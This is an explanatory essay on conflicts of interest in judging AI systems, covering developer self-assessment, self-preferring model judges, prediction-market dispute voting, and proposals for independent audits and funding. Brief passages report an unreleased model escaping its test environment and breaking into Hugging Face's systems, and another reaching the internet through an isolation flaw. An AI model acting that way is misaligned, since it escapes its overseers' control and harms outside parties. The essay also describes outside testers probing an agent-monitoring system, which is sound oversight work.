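# When the judge has a stake: conflicts of interest in AI evaluation and oversight

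## What a resolver is, and how a stake can bend a verdict

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes others an impartial judgement stands to gain or lose by what they decide. Courts and auditors have dealt with this problem for centuries. In artificial intelligence (AI), it arises wherever someone has to judge whether a system is safe, whether it has become dangerously capable, or whether its answer was good. The judge is often the system's developer or the system itself.

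On 1 September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before the release, it had to decide whether the model could stand in for the specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to new chemical and biological weapons. A model that can do this crosses one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of this threshold. Anthropic had run most of the tests itself.

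A model, like a company, can have a stake in the verdict it gives. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies model judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of language models. Each judge ranked answers to medical questions, including its own, and placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. This held even for the model Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

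The last case is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of real events. When traders contest an outcome, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on it. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a prominent UMA voter known as "Scout" admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and defended the practice. It also summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis, which found that at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome in roughly one in five disputes.

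A resolver is whoever gives the verdict that others treat as the truth on a question. Anthropic, the judge model and the token holders are all resolvers. A critic who rejects Anthropic's ruling is not a resolver, however good the criticism, because the release went ahead on the basis of that ruling. A stake is anything the resolver gains or loses depending on which verdict it gives. A fee that recurs only after a favourable verdict is therefore a stake, but a flat fee is not. Stakes need not be harmful, and designers of dispute systems create some on purpose, such as a deposit that a voter forfeits for a wrong answer. A stake is a problem when it favours one particular answer regardless of the truth.

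Ground truth is the answer people check a claim, score or prediction against, and it is easy to confuse with the resolver's verdict. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five language models answer 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA voters had already decided, and scored the models using the votes as ground truth. The best model agreed with the voters 89.58% of the time. This figure measures only agreement, so a model would be marked wrong for correctly answering a question the voters had got wrong.

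### Where a stake can act

The verdict comes at the end of a longer process, and an interest can enter at any stage of it. Somebody first has to choose the question. In the weapons ruling, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". The biology experts on its testing panel gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it offered, which on Anthropic's scale means that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4. So the same evidence supports "no" to the question that Anthropic asked and "yes" to the milder question of whether the model speeds up the work of experts. (Anthropic also has a lower threshold, for help with known weapons, and treats the model as having crossed it.)

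A resolver also applies criteria, the rule that turns evidence into a yes or a no. Traders on Polymarket exchanged over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders could not agree on whether that was a suit, as Wen and colleagues recount. The voters ruled that it was not. Whoever gives the verdict has power over the outcome when the criteria are vague, but precise criteria shift that power to whoever drafts them. AI developers mostly draft their own criteria. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its capability thresholds, and an internal group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework.

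A resolver can also select the evidence, by dropping a test or discounting a result. Anthropic's September document contains an example of each. The company plans to retire a test of whether a model can design viral DNA that evades gene-synthesis firms' screening, because it doubts that good scores mean working viruses. It also ran a simulated influence campaign in which a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because models have outgrown the test and its targets were simulated people. Retiring the DNA test hardly serves the company, since the result was reassuring (Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one virus in ten), but discounting the manipulation score set aside an unwelcome finding. Both reasons may well be sound, but outsiders can't tell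 whether a disinterested judge would have made the same choices.

A verdict can be wrong even when the question, the criteria and the evidence are all public. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, and anyone could check this. Someone proposed "Yes" anyway, and the question resolved to "Yes" despite a challenge. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the case in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* to argue that public evidence cannot by itself protect a settlement.

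A remedy may address only one of these stages. For example, if an outside laboratory runs the developer's chosen tests against the developer's thresholds, only the final step is independent of the developer.

### Lies, motivated judgement and tilt

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that no man may judge his own cause because his interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably ..." A corrupted resolver knows the right answer and gives another, while a biased resolver believes the verdict. Madison thought bias was certain and corruption only fairly likely, so most of the danger comes from people who are not lying.

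The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule gives an example from tennis in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). Small tournaments often have no referees in the early rounds, so players call the balls that land on their own side. Each has a reason to be fair, because the opponent can retaliate. Vermeule writes that self-serving bias creeps in anyway, even between players who are trying to cooperate, and that the biased calls become blatant late in the match, when little time remains for retaliation. He offers this as an analogy, without a count of line calls, but it illustrates how motivated judgement can gradually become cheating as the restraints weaken.

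Model judges do not fit either description. A judge model collects no money when its own answer wins. It may have nothing else to gain, in which case it has no stake, but its rankings can still be systematically biased towards its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines this self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior output over a similarly inferior output from another model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own even when another model had produced it. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect survives careful controls.

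A single wrong pass looks the same from outside whichever of these causes produced it, but the remedies differ. A fine may deter a resolver who lies, but it does much less to one who sincerely believes the verdict. In that case it makes more sense to set the criteria before the results come in, or to hide whose work is under review. Nobody can fine a language model, so the options are to measure its bias and correct for it, or to find another judge.

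### When a false verdict pays

For deliberate falsehood there is a simple incentive condition. Let G be what the resolver gains from a false verdict over a true one, p the probability that someone detects the falsehood, and F the penalty on detection. A false verdict pays when

G > p × F.

Suppose a testing firm has a $100,000 contract with a developer, who will renew it only if the model passes. The model deserves to fail. The penalty for a false pass is $1 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000, and the firm comes out $50,000 ahead on average by lying. At 20% the expected penalty is $200,000, and lying costs the firm $100,000 on average. The balance tips at 10%. (If detection also cost the firm its renewal, it would tip a little earlier, at about 9%.)

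The fine in this example is ten times the prize, but it still fails to deter when the chance of detection is 5%. Doubling that chance would deter as much as doubling the fine. The size of the prize matters just as much. If one pass secured five years of renewals, G would be $500,000 and the chance of detection would have to reach 50%.

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prediction markets. Their proposed system estimates how much a false outcome would be worth to a manipulator, and it allows a vote on a disputed market only if controlling that vote would put at least as much money at risk. That money is at risk only if a trusted second tier can review the vote and declare the majority wrong. UMA has no such tier. Its winning vote defines the correct outcome, so under its rules a manipulator who wins has not voted falsely, and p is effectively zero. The manipulator is deterred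 only indirectly, by the prospect that a corrupted oracle would lower the value of their own tokens.

The formula assumes that the resolver can pay the penalty. A firm with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, whatever the legal penalty, and at 20% detection its expected loss is $40,000, so lying is profitable again. The formula also omits reputation, which could deter lying or encourage it. A scandal might cost far more than the fine, but a reputation for leniency might attract developers who want to pass. It doesn't account for honest mistakes either. If the penalty also falls on resolvers who err in good faith, they may start to fail every borderline case or refuse the hard ones. The formula also leaves out harm to third parties, so a false pass for a harmless chatbot is as tempting as one for a model that helps people build weapons if the contracts are worth the same.

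Even when a resolver would gain on balance from a false verdict, it may not give one. Two days after Anthropic's ruling, OpenAI ruled against its own product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That verdict required OpenAI to strengthen its protections but did not block the release. The size of a stake depends on what follows from the verdict, so OpenAI had less at stake than the word "Critical" suggests, and the case is weaker evidence of candour than it looks.

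### The rule against judging one's own cause

Lawyers have long addressed this problem with the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own cause." Vermeule traces it to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. In Bonham's Case of 1610, an English court held that a college of physicians with the power to punish unlicensed doctors could not be judge and party at once. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court found that a court had violated a defendant's rights because the judge had a financial interest in a conviction.

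The rule against judging a case in which one has an interest applies even without proof that the interest changed anything. In 1852 the House of Lords disqualified a Lord Chancellor who had held shares in a canal company whose case he heard, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. Thomas Hobbes had given the reasoning two centuries earlier when he wrote that an arbitrator who profits from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe".

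Vermeule himself considers the maxim a misleading half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries, and each Supreme Court justice rules on motions asking that justice to step aside. Sometimes no impartial body exists, or creating one would sacrifice too much expertise or independence. Vermeule would therefore ask whether a conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it does more good than harm. Courts make a similar allowance under the "rule of necessity", which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, sums up in a federal court's phrase: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The rule lets judges hear cases about judges' pay, for example. Vermeule is unconvinced even there, and suggests that a case should perhaps not go ahead if no impartial judge can hear it.

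Few people are qualified to judge AI systems, and many of them have ties to AI companies. For example, the people best able to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist are about as scarce as the specialists themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. As a concession to this scarcity, it would let other members of the audit team keep theirs if they disclosed it.

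Much of the evidence in AI evaluation is also secret, some of it for good reason, whereas a court can at least give the case file to a second judge. Anthropic's weapons testers, for example, mostly worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards, which a company can't give to every sceptic who wants to repeat the tests.

The hardest problem is that the outcome may never be observed. If an inspector wrongly passes a bridge, it may collapse and expose the error. But nobody is going to have a team build a weapon to settle whether Mythos 5.1 can replace a weapons specialist. If no attack occurs, the model may have been incapable, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. So p in the formula may be close to zero however large the fine, and an honest resolver never learns whether the verdict was right.

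People who have thought about the problem have reached four broad positions:

- Developers know their systems best, so they should go on judging them, and should publish enough for others to catch them out.
- The verdict, or at least a check on it, belongs with third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its systems or check its claims and have no financial interest in a pass.
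- Anyone should be able to contest a verdict by putting up money and losing it if wrong, as in an optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a proposed answer as true unless someone pays to dispute it.
- People should fix the rules in advance and leave their application to software or model judges, which hold no shares and place no bets.

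## The case for developers grading themselves in public

The industry today roughly lets developers judge their own systems as long as they publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the fullest defence of this arrangement. In its report on outside testing, the Forum writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". People can make this case and still accept that the developer has a stake in the results.

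### Why the developer should judge

A model's developers know how they trained it, which tools and prompts improve its performance most, and which tests have given misleading results before. The Forum credits them with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". It adds that few outsiders are qualified and that those who are share no technical standards, so two of them can examine the same model and produce results that are hard to compare.

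A developer's inside knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will foresee what its model can do. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

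The work also has to be fast. OpenAI published its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) about eleven weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report. A review that long would take more than a third of the time between OpenAI's two releases. In 2024 Anthropic decided against having even its own board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up.

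Giving outside assessors access also creates security risks. The unprotected versions that weapons testers use are dangerous if they leak, and details of how a safeguard works can help someone get round it. The Forum would therefore give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and expect them to prove they can protect it.

This rule protects the public by keeping an unprotected model out of the wrong hands, but it also keeps training methods secret, which mainly protects the company. A developer can cite either interest when it limits an assessor's access. Secrecy can also favour outside assessors. OpenAI concedes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and the Forum itself thinks outsiders may be especially helpful in classified areas. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting outside assessors in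 a secure environment on its own premises, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, so at least some of the security risk looks manageable.

An informed judge may still be dishonest, so the case also depends on people who could expose a false report. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the executive in charge of the policy. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted to misrepresent a finding would have to count on many colleagues keeping quiet. But those colleagues may hold shares, which would give them some of the same conflict of interest as the company.

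Reputation and the courts also put outside pressure on developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. But a lawsuit usually requires an injury, and a model wrongly passed as safe may never cause one that anyone can trace to it.

Publication is supposed to cover what these pressures miss. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a goal of building an in-house system that would find ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. In October it said it had met the goal, almost three months early, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set out the original wording and the comparison behind that judgment. Anthropic judged its own work, but it had published the criterion eight months earlier, so readers can at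 least check whether it later changed the criterion.

Outside experts can also publicly disagree with a developer's published report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did so in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR relied on private data as well as the public report.

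### From threshold to verdict

A company's self-assessment starts with a threshold that the company writes. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much detail this requires. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating. Doubling means that two normal years of progress happen in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. Doubling the speed of progress would raise that yearly factor to 9 × 9 = 81.

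OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs them with lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

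The company then runs its tests, usually starting with those that take the least effort. OpenAI uses automated evaluations as proxies for the danger and decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score helps rule out the danger. Because a model can score high without having crossed the threshold, OpenAI also looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as whether human experts can get harmful help from the model.

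A test only measures what the testers manage to get out of a model. Drawing out its full ability, through better prompts, better tools or repeated attempts, is called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a common element of developers' policies, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer's stake in the result could influence this work without anyone noticing, because a half-hearted effort produces a reassuring score and readers can't detect the lack of effort from the score alone. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Its own assessment was that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

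Test results alone don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes its decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated research, it admitted that the conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Expertise matters most in judgements of this kind, but they are also where motivated reasoning is hardest to detect.

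Finally, both companies publish a system card for a major release. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It may redact trade secrets, private data and anything that could help an attacker, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so heavy that readers can't judge the overall risk for themselves. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, its board or its trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy.

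### Who signs off, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, only after approving the report.

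As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The Trust can also demand an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body must find the safety argument adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level. Company boards can generally check their executives by overruling them, but directors, like executives, have a duty to the firm.

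A decision at release may come too late, since a model can do damage during training, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. For example, before employees can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

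OpenAI wants such reviews to rest eventually on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough, so a lack of alarming results would not be sufficient. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Critics could challenge particular steps in a safety case if OpenAI let them read it.

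### What California and New York require

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and legislators have built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far they involved outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report them.

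New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Both laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties but still rely mainly on the developer's own account. SB 53 lets each company choose its thresholds and tests. A company must describe its use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any. The attorney general can sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it can also protect a biased developer that sincerely believes a convenient verdict.

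The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and RAISE allows up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. Even if detection is certain, a single $1 million fine can't deter a false verdict worth more than that to the company. Most of the deterrence would have to come from lost reputation.

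### The objection, and the reply

The main objection is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and profits from a pass. The sums involved can be enormous. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The company can also revise its thresholds as its models approach them. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. The July revision clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and it logs every change, but people who read the log have no power to reverse the changes.

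A company also decides what to do with the results of its own evaluations. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has declined to promise a pause that would apply whatever its competitors do, arguing that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Crossing a threshold is now less likely to force a pause, so Anthropic has less reason to deny that it has crossed one, but admitting it also does less to protect the public.

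The company also employs the testers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*, so outsiders had to weigh the newspaper's account against the company's.

Defenders can reply that developers do act against their commercial interest. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them reached the internet through a flaw in its isolation. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market launch, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions are evidence against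 the view that the companies will always choose speed. They are weaker evidence that the companies' self-assessments are accurate, because a company that is willing to stop when it sees danger may still be slow to notice it.

The developers also concede much of the objection. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its safety recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which safety arguments are adequate. It calls its own use of outside reviewers an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. OpenAI backs mandatory national safety rules, along with California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. So both companies defend self-assessment largely as the best arrangement until enough competent outsiders exist. In the meantime, developers strongly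 influence how fast those outsiders gain experience. Under the practice the Forum describes, developers call in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

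## The case for independent evaluators

Advocates of independent evaluation want to take this influence away from developers. Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Advocates can accept that developers know their models best, but they argue that whoever grades a model shouldn't depend on its developer for fees, future work or a job.

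Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases are good evidence that additional review helps, but weaker evidence that independence does, since a skilled consultant paid by the developer might have found the same flaws.

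Independence matters more once a tester has found something unwelcome and the company has a launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits, warns that companies' own safety teams can face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. An outside evaluator can resist such pressure only if it has little to lose by doing so.

### What an audit can establish

Under the proposal, led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a study of the public chatbot would not qualify as an audit. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

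Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the others. A developer might have a well-guarded public product and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it.

How much a clean result means depends on how hard the auditors looked. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

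| Level | Time and access | What a clean result supports | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | The system has no glaring problem | Abilities that need better elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, samples of logs, versions without safeguards | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules wherever auditors looked | Problems where nobody looked; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
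| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no major undisclosed training run, and most concealment would have come to light | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separately chosen teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

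The levels measure confidence in the finding, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. In the proposal's examples, an AAL-1 auditor reports that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor can add that the audit team reproduced the company's evaluations and that the company followed its release procedure.

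At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's statements at face value. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer can still pass on the developer's bias, because the developer supplied much of the evidence.

The proposal tightens its independence rules as the levels rise. AAL-1 needs only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 adds limits on revenue from one client and on staff moving between auditor and developer. The requirement that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit starts only at AAL-3. But in January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use. The proposal projected AAL-2 by the middle of the year and AAL-3 in early 2027 at best, so the developer may still pay for the audits that are feasible soonest.

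The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Independent evaluations in 2026 were shorter than the AAL-2 timescale. METR's work at Anthropic took three weeks, and its investigation of the Hugging Face breach with the research organisation Redwood Research involved six days on site at OpenAI.

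### Rules for the auditor

Many of the proposal's conflict rules come from finance. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms would keep audits strictly separate from other services, such as consulting, so that a firm could not go easy on a client to protect a larger contract.

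The shortage of experts leads to some concessions on independence. For example, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left an AI company could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it.

Auditors should also avoid "material" dependence on any one client. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which auditors of frontier AI could hardly meet. An audit firm that serves only frontier developers, each paying the same amount, needs seven clients to keep each one's share below 15% (1/7 is about 14%) and ten to bring it down to 10%. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. If each hired one auditor, only one audit firm of this kind could meet the 15% limit. To address this, the proposal suggests a higher limit or more clients from outside frontier AI.

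In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued a shorter standard for individual evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. The developer may not make payment depend on the results. The evaluator chooses the methods, including how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success, so it can do more than confirm the developer's own tests. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer.

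AEF-1 is stricter about shares than the auditing proposal, which lets team members other than the lead auditor keep theirs if they disclose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that under AEF-1, evaluators should step aside if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company. This removes the stake from the evaluation. When evaluators only disclose a stake, readers have to allow for it themselves, which is difficult when they can't see the evidence and don't know how far the stake influenced the finding.

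Even under a ban on paying for results, a developer can still choose to rehire only the evaluators that pass its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this gap and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Whether a developer can reward a lenient evaluator depends on who makes the appointment, who provides the money and who decides what the public reads. There are six main designs:

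| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication | Where a stake may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hired | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the contract | Repeat business |
| Philanthropically funded | Evaluator volunteers, developer admits | Donors | Evaluator, within the access agreement | Continued access; donors' priorities |
| Pooled industry fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund's rules | The industry's willingness to keep paying |
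| Assigned by a regulator | Regulator | Usually the developer | Regulator's rules | The regulator's favour |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government, often by agreement with the developer | Political priorities |
| Rival developer | The two companies | Each pays for its own tests | Each publishes its own findings | A competitor's failure, or a quiet truce |

Evaluation is easiest to set up when the developer hires the evaluator. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture on an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues compare such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another. An evaluator in such a market can win a contract without lying, simply by being more cautious about bad news than a competitor.

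When developers choose which results to share, those results can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could have the company test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the US government's AI safety institute. Suppose ten developers each have a model tested accurately, and five of the models fail. If only the developers whose models passed share their results, the government sees no failures. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give evaluators control of their own reports. Developers could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redacted material affected the conclusions.

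Evaluators funded by donations don't depend on the developer's fees, but they still need its permission for access. A developer may be slow to invite back an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. Donors may also have views about AI risk, and an evaluator might hesitate to tell a funder who fears catastrophe that the risk is low. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support the field.

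Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million from a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million from one that spends $100 billion. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the smaller sum would pay for about ten of the cheapest AAL-2 audits. The main obstacle is therefore probably getting companies to agree to pay for evaluators they can't choose, rather than the amount of money.

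Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay into a fund that neither they nor the evaluators would help govern. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan of their tests. A committee would compare the bids first on competence and security, and only then on price. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. Economists tested a similar way of appointing and paying auditors at factories in Gujarat, India.

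The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. Its administrator would not see the findings, so that they could not influence who got the next job. The plan also sets aside money for other evaluators to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block the repeats. These second measurements, known as back-checks, could raise the chance of detecting a false pass. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that there was too little to judge, so the company would not pass by withholding it.

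This is the most complete separation of evaluator and evaluated yet proposed, but most of it has yet to be set up, including the fund administrator and the body that would decide who qualifies as an evaluator. A voluntary fund would be quicker to create but easier to underfund. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so the company could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

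Regulators in other industries already assign evaluators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert and may appoint the expert itself, at the firm's expense. This takes the choice of expert away from the firm without charging taxpayers. The expert may still want to please the regulator, which could make the review too harsh if the regulator already suspects the firm.

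A government institute goes further, because the company doesn't pay the evaluator at all. Its staff are public employees, with no contract to renew with the developer. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such institutes, according to NAAIMES (2026), the network's guidance for third-party evaluators. But a government may want its national AI companies to succeed, or a minister may want a tough verdict before an election. Kalkar and colleagues also cite changes of political direction and caps on public salaries as reasons to keep the body that licenses evaluators outside government.

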